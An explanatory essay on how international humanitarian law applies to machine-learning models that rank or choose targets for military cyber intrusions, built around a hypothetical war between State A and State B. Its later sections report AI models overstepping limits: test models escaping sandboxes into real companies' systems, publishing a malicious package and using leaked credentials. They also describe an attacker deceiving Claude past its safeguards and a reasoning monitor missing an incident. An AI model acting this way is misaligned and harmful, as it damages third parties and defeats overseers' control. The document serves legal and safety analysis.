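# Human control over machine-learned target selection in cyber operations

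## What rules govern the choice of targets in war, and where do cyber operations fit?

Military cyber units intrude into computer systems, meaning they gain access without the owner's permission, to spy on an adversary or to disrupt, damage or alter the systems. A sizeable country has many thousands of potential targets, and someone has to choose among them. A target-selection model uses machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, to score, rank or choose targets. An officer may examine every proposal the model makes, or there may be very little human checking.

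International humanitarian law (IHL), which many militaries call the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war, including what a military may target and how much care it must take. States wrote most of it with shells and bombs in mind. The *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), a set of posts from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, West Point, reports that states broadly agree the existing law also governs military AI throughout its life cycle. There is much less agreement on what the law requires of a cyber operation in practice.

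### When the law applies

IHL applies only during an armed conflict. A conflict between states exists once they use armed force against each other, whether or not anyone has declared war. A conflict within a state exists only if the fighting reaches a certain intensity and the non-state side is an organised armed group. A cyber intrusion with no link to an armed conflict falls under other law, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention.

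Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, reviews recent diplomacy in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). A UN working group on the security of information technology reaffirmed in its 2025 final report that IHL covers what states do in cyberspace. It stressed that this holds only in armed conflict and cautioned against invoking IHL in a way that could legitimise conflict. Biller finds that states made no real progress on when cyber operations alone would start an armed conflict. That gap matters less once two states are at war, because cyber operations that form part of the war then fall under IHL.

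A military maps foreign networks, trains its models and plants hidden access well before any fighting, and the rules on attacks do not yet govern that preparation. A few duties under international humanitarian law (IHL) do apply in peacetime. For example, states must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their own control against the effects of attacks, according to *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions.

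### Additional Protocol I and the states outside it

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which are universally accepted, mainly protect people who are out of the fight or in enemy hands, such as the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians under occupation. The rules on weapons and tactics developed separately and are known as "Hague" law, after the treaties that states concluded in that city. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, merged "Geneva" and "Hague" law in its rules on the conduct of hostilities. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2016) counts those rules among the Protocol's most important developments for this reason.

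The rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage.

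Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

Article 57, the rule on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

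The ICRC's example of a power grid applies easily to computer networks. If one discrete part of the grid becomes a military objective, the attacker may strike only that part and must not cause excessive damage to the rest of the grid or to the civilian infrastructure that draws electricity from it.

Most of these duties apply only to attacks, which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. How that definition applies to a cyber intrusion is the most persistent dispute in the field. Some protections apply even when an operation is not an attack. For instance, belligerents must respect and protect medical facilities at all times.

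Several states attached declarations to the Protocol about what they expect a commander to know, which the Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Australia declared that commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information from all sources available to them at the relevant time. Austria declared that the information "actually available at the time of the decision" is decisive. Algeria interprets "feasible" precautions as those feasible given the circumstances and the information and means at hand. Nobody drafting these texts had a ranking model in mind. A model's score is available to the commander who receives it, but it is harder to say whether a commander who cannot see what produced the score has *assessed* any information.

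The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 175 parties to the Protocol as of July 2026, including China, Russia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, France and North Korea. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it on the day it opened for signature in December 1977 but never ratified it. India, Israel and Türkiye never signed it. So the treaty does not bind several of the states most often associated with offensive cyber operations.

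Customary international law also binds those states. It consists of unwritten rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal obligation. The ICRC's study of customary IHL lists distinction as its first rule, and the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1* cites Article 48 of the Protocol as treaty practice in support. States therefore share the core targeting rules whether or not they have joined the Protocol. They can still differ over the details, and they differ more over the duty to review new weapons than over distinction.

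### The Tallinn Manual

No treaty deals specifically with cyber operations in war, so lawyers usually begin with the Tallinn Manual, in which independent experts restate how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, sponsors the manual. The CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page explains that the first edition, published in 2013, concentrated on the gravest operations, including those during armed conflict. Tallinn Manual 2.0, written by nineteen experts and published in 2017, added the more common incidents that states face in peacetime. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* reported at the time that the experts met with legal advisers from over 35 states to consult them before publication.

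The Manual consists of short, numbered rules on which the experts reached consensus. A commentary under each rule explains it and records where the experts disagreed.

Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual defines a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland explains in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that the rule covers only what all the experts supported. A majority also counted the need to replace physical components as damage, and a minority would have included a broader loss of function. A lawyer who cites "the Tallinn Manual" on attacks may therefore be relying on a unanimous rule, a majority reading or a minority opinion, which differ considerably in persuasive force.

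None of the three binds a state. States make international law through treaties and custom, and expert writing is only a subsidiary means of determining what that law is. *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* (Boer, 2019) quotes Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, describing the Manual as "a restatement of the law. It does not make law". The CCDCOE also states that the text represents its authors' views and not those of NATO, the centre or any state.

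The official positions of states carry more weight, but only 37 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, have published one on international law in cyberspace. This figure comes from *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, an article by Khotcholava (2026) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The exact legal significance of such statements is unsettled. Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, considers that they at least help to interpret the treaties and count as evidence of what states believe customary law requires. Many of the statements are also quite general. Biller, also writing for the Lieber Institute, describes states in 2025 as affirming that IHL applies while declining to say how they read "attack", "military objective" or "collateral damage" in a cyber setting.

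In 2021 the CCDCOE launched the Tallinn Manual 3.0 project, a five-year effort to produce a third edition, again with Schmitt as director, and invited experts around the world to comment on the existing rules. The revision is to draw on state practice, official statements, the work of international organisations and scholarship. Like its predecessors, it will not be binding. Work was apparently still under way in June 2025, when *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, announced that two of the institute's scholars had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The five years end in 2026, but the new edition does not seem to have appeared, and Liivoja was still using Tallinn Manual 2.0 in September.

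The 2017 Manual acknowledges, in defining "software agents" and "worms", that such programs can operate autonomously, but it does not examine the legal or operational consequences, as Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. Anyone applying the Manual to a model that picks targets therefore has to reason from rules that the experts wrote for cyber operations in general.

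### Espionage and effects operations

An intrusion can be used for espionage or to produce effects. In espionage, the intruder collects information from a system and tries to leave it working as before, if only to avoid notice. An effects operation disrupts, damages or alters the system. When lawyers first took up the subject in the late 1990s, they spoke of "computer network exploitation" and "computer network attack", terms that *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* recounts. The second term was unfortunate because much of what engineers call an attack is not one under IHL.

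Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an effects operation. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja (2024) describes how it infected computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that had no network connection and changed the frequency setting that determines how fast the centrifuges spin. Reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. Liivoja and Väljataga note that it needed human help to get into the plant but then manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers. It was therefore an autonomous cyber capability, meaning software that carries out a cyber task without real-time human control. However, its makers had chosen the target in advance, and a target-selection model can take over that choice.

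IHL treats spying and attack very differently. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow belligerents to take the measures they need to obtain information about the enemy, and copying files is hard to describe as an act of violence. A military at war may therefore have considerable freedom to spy on a civilian telephone company through its network, but no right to attack that network unless it has become a military objective.

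The technical difference is much smaller. Both operations start with the same search for a way in, and intruders can use the same access to copy documents and later to wipe disks. Militaries make use of this. Biller's account for the Lieber Institute lists "pre-positioning" inside adversary networks among the usual wartime cyber activities, along with disrupting infrastructure that serves both civilian and military users. The defender may find it extremely difficult or even impossible to tell whether an intruder has come to spy or to cause physical damage. The ICRC warns that such a state may imagine the worst case and react far more strongly than it would to espionage alone.

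The rules that apply to a ranked list of systems to intrude upon therefore depend on how operators use it. If they only collect information from the systems at the top, the law on attacks hardly applies. If they use the same list a month later to shut those systems down, distinction, proportionality and precautions may all apply to a choice that a model made for another purpose.

### Human control and the review of new weapons

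Meaningful human control is the contested standard for how far people must understand, direct and be able to stop a system that selects targets. The ICRC bases its version on the targeting rules. Because people must comply with those rules, it argues, commanders and operators need enough control over a weapon to make the judgements that a particular attack requires.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This assessment is called an Article 36 review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses reviews of cyber weapons as a guide to assessing AI systems.

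### The case of State A and State B

In a hypothetical case, State A is at war with State B, and both are parties to Additional Protocol I. State A's cyber command has mapped 100,000 systems in State B that it can reach. Of these, 1,000 are military objectives, including any dual-use systems (those serving both civilian and military users) that meet the definition in Article 52(2). The other 99,000 are civilian objects.

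State A's commander wants to disrupt the supply of missiles, spare parts and radar components to State B's air defences, and the transport that moves them. A target-selection model ranks all 100,000 systems for that purpose. Each system it puts forward is a nomination until a human approves it.

Military objectives make up one per cent of the map. An officer who drew 200 systems at random could expect two military objectives and 198 civilian systems, so the model must do far better than chance for its list to be of any legal use. No one in State A knows that the true number of military objectives is 1,000. The officers have only network scans, intelligence reports of varying age and the model's analysis of both.

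The commander's purpose also differs from the legal test. A submarine base's network may be a military objective even if it plays no part in air-defence supply. A haulage firm's booking system might rank near the top because the firm once moved radar parts, even though it now carries only groceries. A system that scores high for relevance to the mission may therefore not be a military objective, and Article 57 requires State A's planners to do everything feasible to verify that it is one before they attack it.

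## What does a machine-learning system do when it ranks or chooses intrusion targets?

State A's commander has a map of 100,000 reachable systems and needs a list short enough for operators to work through. Getting from the map to an operation involves several separate tasks, and State A could give a model one or all of them.

### From a network map to an operation

Software first builds an inventory of the machines that answer on State B's networks, the programs they run and how they connect to each other. This step need not involve machine learning.

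State A then has to infer who owns each system and what it is for, which a scan rarely shows. The scan might show that a database server in a provincial town runs a common stock-keeping program, but not whether the stock is radar parts or tinned food. A model can combine the scan with intelligence reports and records of traffic between machines to produce a guess such as "air force supply depot". Distinction depends on this guess more than on anything else in the process. If the model labels a grocery haulier as an air force contractor, every later step relies on that label.

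For each system, the model also estimates how likely State A's operators are to get in and how much they would gain. In the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska of Sciences Po Paris lists finding weaknesses in a target, such as outdated software, among the military uses of AI in cyber operations. The gain is probably harder to estimate than the chance of getting in, because it depends on what the commander wants at the time.

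Ranking turns the two estimates into one number and sorts the systems by it. A simple version multiplies them:

Score = probability of access × value of access

Suppose the model gives an air force depot a 0.2 probability of access and a value of 20, for a score of 4. The haulage firm that once moved radar parts now carries groceries. Its booking system gets a probability of 0.9 because the firm's security is poor, and a value of 5 because of its old records, for a score of 4.5. The firm therefore ranks above the depot, even though the model's arithmetic is correct.

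Selecting means setting a cutoff in the ranked list, such as the top 200 systems or a minimum score. The cutoff may depend mostly on how many operators are free. A person or program then enters the selected systems to collect information or cause an effect.

### Why a high score is not a legal finding

Engineers train a model by adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded outcomes of past examples. A cyber command will have good records of whether its operators got into a system and whether analysts found the material useful, so access and intelligence value are natural things to predict.

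Neither ease of access nor intelligence value appears in the definition of a military objective. A badly maintained server is easy to enter whether it belongs to an air force or a school. If civilian systems tend to have weaker defences, a model that favours easy access will rank them higher. Favouring intelligence value creates a similar problem, because civilian businesses often hold information about soldiers and officials. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, describes a Russia-linked espionage group that broke into at least three suppliers of hotel guest WiFi to reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. A model trained to predict intelligence value would rank such suppliers highly, but that would not make them military objectives.

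Some criminals already choose targets mostly by which ones they can get into. One operator in the same report, whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group, searched 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that developers had left in the code. Those keys, and others stolen from programmers' accounts, gave the operator a way into most of the confirmed victims.

As with the haulage firm, a system can lose its military use and still score high until someone updates the data. State A could instead train its model on past decisions by its lawyers. Its predictions would then be closer to the law, but they would still be predictions of what lawyers approved in earlier cases, based on the files they had then. State A would have to test the model to find out how often it is wrong.

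An officer who sees a score of "0.9" beside a nominated target could also easily take it for 90 per cent confidence that the target is lawful, when it is the estimated chance of getting in.

### Three roles for a model

When the model has the least authority, it only ranks possible targets, and a human decides which to approve. State A's officer approves or rejects each nomination after examining the evidence for it. The model still has considerable influence, because the officer will probably never look at the systems ranked below the cutoff.

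State A could also have officers and lawyers approve a list first and let the model select from it. If they approve 300 systems, the model might choose which to enter on a given night based on which have become reachable. People then make the legal judgement about every system before the operation starts, but the list becomes less current as the model works through it. State A also needs technical barriers that restrict the model to the list.

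A model can also find and engage targets itself. The commander gives it an aim, such as disrupting air-defence supply, and perhaps some limits. The model then searches for targets, makes inferences about them, ranks them and acts, without a human approving any particular target. The software most likely to work this way today is an AI agent, a program built around a language model that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out.

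A military could turn a system it bought to advise its officers into one that acts on its own rankings, with little engineering and no change to the model. The model produces a list of machines, and a programmer can pass that list straight to an intrusion tool. Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that cyber operations are already digital, so they avoid the problems of sensing and physical movement that arise when a military puts AI into a vehicle or a weapon.

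### Fixed rules and learned ones

Software can select targets by fixed rules, without machine learning. A programmer might write a rule that puts a system on the target list if it runs the air force's own inventory program and is on a military network, and leaves all others off. Stuxnet relied on fixed conditions of this kind. A lawyer can read such a rule beforehand and ask what would happen if a civilian supplier ran the same program, and the result will be the same every time.

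A learned model uses a large number of numerical parameters set by training, rather than a condition that someone has written. A lawyer cannot read a rule off these parameters, and testers find out how the model behaves mainly by trying it on examples. The model may recognise a depot that State B has moved to new software under a new name, where a fixed rule would miss it. But it may also score two similar depots very differently for reasons that no one can reconstruct, and retraining can reorder the list even though the commander's policy has not changed.

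People can choose a target in advance and use machine learning only to recognise it. DeepLocker, malware that IBM Research built, uses AI to recognise its preselected target, for example by face, voice or location, and then acts without further instructions. The model's errors still matter because it might mistake someone else for the target.

Agents built on language models complicate the contrast because people instruct them in ordinary sentences. An instruction such as "Touch only the systems on this list" only influences the model's output, as the rest of its input text does, even though it is worded like a fixed rule. That influence may weaken as the work goes on.

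### Who chose the targets in known operations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it described as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. Klonowska, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the targets as pre-selected. They included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it. With little human supervision, Claude then looked for weaknesses, collected passwords, identified the accounts with the most privileges and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

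So humans chose the organisations, and the AI made many of the choices inside them. In espionage, that division has limited consequences under IHL, and this campaign had no reported link to an armed conflict. It would matter a great deal in an effects operation, because only one part of an organisation's network may be a military objective, as in the ICRC's power grid example. For example, a commander who approves "the port authority" as a target has not yet considered whether the agent may shut down the server that sells ferry tickets.

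In the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, humans still set the targets and reviewed what the AI stole, according to the company's report. In most of these operations, the AI carried out or coordinated the intrusion.

The Russia-linked group is the most relevant case because it operated against one of the parties to an armed conflict during that conflict. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage actor. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its most frequent targets were Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic staff. Its agents tested whether security products could detect its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until the products could not. Other automated workflows sent phishing emails (messages that trick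 people into giving up access) and monitored for successes. The human operator intervened mainly to refine the workflows.

Until recently, legal scholars could write that no public report described an autonomous cyber capability being used in an armed conflict. If Anthropic's account is right, that is no longer true, at least for espionage. The group also used AI to build phishing target lists from public sources, which comes close to target selection. People seem to have decided whom to spy on, and the AI helped work out where to send the emails.

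No public report appears to describe a model that chose its own targets for an effects operation in an armed conflict. US officials have spoken about cyber operations in Venezuela and Iran, but they have not described such a model. CyberScoop quotes a Pentagon official named Lyons on how such operations can prepare conditions for other forces, but the quote does not explain how anyone picked the targets. The role of cyber operations in Venezuela is also uncertain. President Trump attributed power cuts during the capture of Nicolás Maduro to a cyberattack, while experts cited by Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, thought the physical strikes alone could plausibly explain them.

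### Test models that entered real systems

The clearest public evidence of models choosing their own targets comes from accidents in testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents.

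All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models reached real systems during evaluations. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke into that company in four separate runs, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and got into one through basic weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious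 software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model had not known existed. That system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to gain further access.

These failures correspond quite closely to stages of target selection. Opus 4.7 misidentified its target, the research model settled for a system it could enter, and Mythos 5 released something that spread to machines it had never assessed.

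In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated. In September it published a fuller assessment and withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It found that they had discounted or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Opus 4.7 had recognised the company as real but assumed it was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name.

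Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own steps came in between.

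The second experiment applies directly to a model that is supposed to stay within an approved list of targets. An instruction is a weak barrier if its effect fades after three steps, but a network filter that blocks every other address would not fade this way. Monitoring the model's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tried a monitor that reads such reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

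These figures are not error rates for a military system. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, in exercises where they were told to break into systems, and no one had designed them to pick lawful targets. Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Accidental internet access does not fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it access.

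### What governments say about their own programmes

The United States is fairly open about wanting AI in offensive cyber operations. Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, reports that US government plans for fiscal year 2027 include over $50 billion for military uses of AI. Other advanced militaries are investing heavily too, but he finds comparable figures harder to establish, so the public record covers the United States more fully than other countries.

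The White House published a seven-page cyber strategy in March 2026. Its six priorities include shaping adversaries' behaviour and promoting AI innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The Pentagon has been preparing its own strategy to turn this into military priorities. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, from early September 2026, anticipated a plan to prepare cyber operations alongside airstrikes and other conventional operations. Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary responsible for cyber policy, said in June that the Pentagon's strategy would set out a "clear and specific vision" for AI across the cyber force. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the strategy since, so any position it takes on human approval of targets is not public.

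US Cyber Command, which runs the country's military cyber operations, received dedicated AI funding for the first time in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It is testing commercial models, and its first AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into both offence and defence.

High demand also creates pressure to automate. Otto reports that Sutton said at a conference in September that requests for cyber operations far exceed what the force can supply. A model that sorts targets would let the same number of operators attempt more operations, though an officer might then spend less time on each nomination. In GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’*, Sutton says she expects the technology to arrive long before the policies and procedures for using it.

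The Army's cyber branch has been the most open about how it divides responsibility for risk between humans and AI agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, describes daily discussions about which risks a human should answer for and which an agent could. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* quotes him as saying that for now "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the Army has let no agent assume risk on its own. The agents in that report do defensive work, hunting for threats inside the Pentagon's own network. But AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes Eubank referring to operations that "defend and attack the network".

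A planned Army programme called ECHOTRIBBLE is openly intended for offensive operations. Documents reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describe agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". "Identified" could mean that people have already approved the targets, or that the agent identifies them itself. In the second case, nobody would have checked the individual systems against the definition of a military objective before the agent acted.

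## When does an intrusion count as an attack?

State A's lawyers have to ask what the operators intend to do to a nominated system before they ask whether it is a military objective. Most of the targeting rules apply only to attacks, so if an operation doesn't count as an attack, State A could act on a model's mistaken nomination of a civilian company without breaking those rules.

Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) point out in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* that US information-warfare doctrine uses "attack" more loosely than the law does, applying it even to jamming or slowing a network. The legal term also differs from "armed attack" in the UN Charter, which concerns when a state may use force in self-defence. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work supported by the CCDCOE, the ICRC and four other institutions, warns against confusing the two in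 *Attack (international humanitarian law)*.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the principle of distinction applies below the threshold of an attack. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, therefore hold that a military operation short of an attack still needs a military target, with exceptions such as espionage and propaganda, although they do not apply that requirement in their own worked example. The US Defense Department's law of war manual allows such operations against civilian objects if the operations are militarily necessary. Some lawyers also doubt that this part of Article 48 reflects customary law, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 12*. If Biggio and Kastelic are right, State A's model has to distinguish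 military systems from civilian ones even when the operators only want to slow a system down.

### What the Tallinn experts agreed on

Under Rule 92 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is an attack if it is expected to cause death, injury, damage or destruction. Rule 30 of the 2013 edition, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, ed., 2013), had the same definition. Its commentary explains that chemical weapons usually have no kinetic effect on their target, yet everyone accepts that using them is an attack, so whether an operation is an attack cannot depend on the means used.

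The harm must be more than trivial, but it can also occur outside the system that the operators enter. If they open a dam's gates through its control system, the resulting flood makes the operation an attack even though the computers still work.

An operation can be an attack even if it fails or rests on a mistake. The experts included an operation that a firewall stops, if it would otherwise probably have caused the harm. They also included an operation against a civilian object that the attacker reasonably mistook for a lawful target, although such an attack would be lawful if the attacker had fully met the duty to verify. The rules on attacks therefore still apply when a model mislabels a target, and the question becomes whether State A checked the label well enough.

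The experts disagreed about disruption without damage. Most thought that blocking email across a whole country would not be an attack under existing law. A minority expected other states to regard it as one if it happened during a war.

### How far states go beyond physical harm

In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Rain Liivoja arranges positions on which cyber operations count as attacks from narrow to broad. The narrowest is that no cyber operation is violent in itself, and nobody seems to endorse it publicly. The other four each have some support among states and experts, and each adds to the kinds of operation that count.

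One view is that an intrusion counts as an attack only if it is expected to cause physical harm. This view follows the text of Rule 92, and Israel has defended it in most detail. Israel argues that the law has never treated psychological warfare, economic sanctions or certain types of electronic warfare as attacks, because they cause no physical damage, and that no separate rule has developed for cyber operations. It counts a loss of function only if physical damage causes the loss or if the loss is part of a chain leading to such damage. For example, cutting the power at a military airfield may be an attack if the attacker expects an aircraft to crash as a result. Denmark and Peru also require physical damage.

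**Replacement of parts.** Under this view, an operation is also an attack if the owner has to replace physical components to get the system working again. Ukraine's defence ministry has adopted this threshold in an internal Green Paper. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, describes the paper in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). Zavorotko presents the threshold as a middle position between the Tallinn majority's view and a broader reading, but according to Liivoja, the majority already held it.

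Under the **loss-of-function** view, an operation that disables a system without damaging it can count as an attack. For France, an operation is an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, and the adversary has to do something to restore it, such as reinstalling a network. France does not count overloading a propaganda website as an attack. Costa Rica counts ransomware as an attack, even though its encryption of the victim's data is reversible. Ireland, Austria, Japan and the ICRC also accept some form of this view.

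Under some states' definitions, an operation that corrupts or destroys data may be an attack even if every system keeps running. Germany's definition includes harmful effects on information stored in a system. Pakistan's includes deleting or manipulating data that critical civilian infrastructure needs to work.

Ireland argues for a broad reading of "attack" because an operation to shut down civilian electricity, banking or communications might otherwise escape essential rules that protect civilians. This is a strong argument from the purpose of the treaty, but Israel's position better fits how states have used the word in the past.

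Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention attacks in their published positions. Twelve lean towards a broad reading, six towards a narrow one, and six take no side. These 24 states are only about an eighth of the UN's members.

Some of the statements are also hard to classify. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic count this as narrow, while the Cyber Law Toolkit counts it as broad. The United Kingdom and Australia compare cyber operations with conventional attacks without saying whether a loss of function is enough. The US manual gives no test for what counts as an attack, but it implies that operations with only reversible or temporary effects do not. Bobenrieth and Watts note that the Pentagon has reissued the manual three times since 2015 without changing the substance of its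 cyber chapter.

Even a clear threshold can be difficult for a state to apply. In December 2023 a cyber operation cut off about 24 million subscribers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for two days. It also disabled bank terminals and relays for air-raid alerts. Zavorotko, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks the operation can plausibly count as an attack under the Green Paper. But lost service and lost money alone do not meet that test, so the conclusion seems to need evidence that Kyivstar had to replace equipment, or that the attackers could foresee injuries when the alerts failed.

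### Is data an object?

Rule 92 refers to damage to "objects", and so do the rules that protect civilian property. Whether deleting a file can count as damage therefore depends partly on whether a file is an object.

Those who say data is not an object rely on the ordinary meaning of "object" as something visible and tangible. Israel, Denmark and Chile take this position, as did most of the Tallinn experts. Their best evidence is how states behave in psychological operations. If all data were an object, replacing the text on an enemy news agency's website would usually be an unlawful attack on a civilian object, yet states frequently conduct such operations.

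The strongest argument against the narrow reading is that it defeats the purpose of IHL. Deleting a country's medical, tax and social security records could harm civilians more than destroying the building that houses them, and the ICRC finds it hard to believe that the law leaves such data unprotected. Mačák's *Military Objectives 2.0* made an early case for treating data as objects. Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania are among the states that extend the protection of civilian objects to data. Supporters answer the point about propaganda by arguing that long and unopposed practice has created a customary exception for psychological operations. That answer works, but it means that the word "object" alone doesn't determine which data an attacker may delete.

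*Attacking Data* argues that contributors in both camps present the debate as a matter of ordinary meaning and treaty purpose, but also seem to be guided by the outcomes they find acceptable. In particular, they argue that digitisation should not make lawful conduct unlawful, or the reverse. Biggio and Kastelic found that only eleven states had taken up the question of whether data is an object. Seven treat it as one, two do not and two want further study.

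Some lawyers would protect only "essential" civilian data. According to Klonowska's workshop report for the Lieber Institute, this is impractical because it is hard to say when data stops being essential. Others separate "process data", which includes AI models, from "content data", which includes the material used to train them. That distinction could matter if State A's list included State B's AI systems.

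Whether data counts as an object matters even when an operation is plainly an attack. Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that disrupts the power supply of two data centres and starts fires in both. One centre runs military simulations, and the other holds civilian social security data. The attacker has to count the lost social security records as civilian harm only if data is an object. Treating data as an object can also narrow the choice of target. If the military software is itself a military objective, the attacker may have to delete it rather than destroy the building, if this brings a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

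### Four entries on State A's list

Suppose State A's officers are considering four of the model's nominations. They want to copy files from an air force depot, plant dormant access in a radar-parts factory, wipe the depot's logistics database and disable the controller of a crane that loads missiles onto trains. The table shows when each operation would be an attack.

| Operation | Physical harm | Replacement of parts | Loss of function | Data |
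|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the depot's files | No | No | No | No |
| Plant dormant access in the factory | No | No | No | No |
| Wipe the depot's database | Only if physical harm is foreseeable | Also if parts need replacing | Also if the depot's system stops working | Yes |
| Disable the crane controller | Only if physical harm is foreseeable, such as a falling load | Also if the controller needs replacing | Yes | Yes |

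Copying data is the easiest case to classify. Germany and Costa Rica expressly say that intruding into a network and copying data is not an attack. Pakistan's list includes the confidentiality of critical civilian infrastructure, so it might cover some copying from a civilian power company, but it is unlikely to cover copying from an air force depot. The entry on dormant access assumes a simple back door that does nothing until an operator uses it.

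The Toolkit includes a hypothetical case relevant to the database, and ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight* reports the analysis. Civilian hackers first flood a civil registry's website with traffic for ten days. This does not appear to be an attack, because the site recovers once the traffic stops. The hackers then delete the registry's records and backups and ruin the software that handles requests. On the loss-of-function view, this is an attack because the state has to rebuild the system. The case would be less clear for a depot that restored its database from a backup within minutes, although the French test requires only that the adversary had to act.

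Whether the operation against the crane counts as an attack depends on the method. If the operators freeze the controls while the crane is holding a missile, the missile may fall and cause physical harm. If they corrupt the controller so badly that engineers have to replace it, the operation also meets Ukraine's threshold. If the engineers only need to reload the software, the operation clearly counts as an attack only under the broader views. The Tallinn majority split over whether having to reinstall an operating system was enough.

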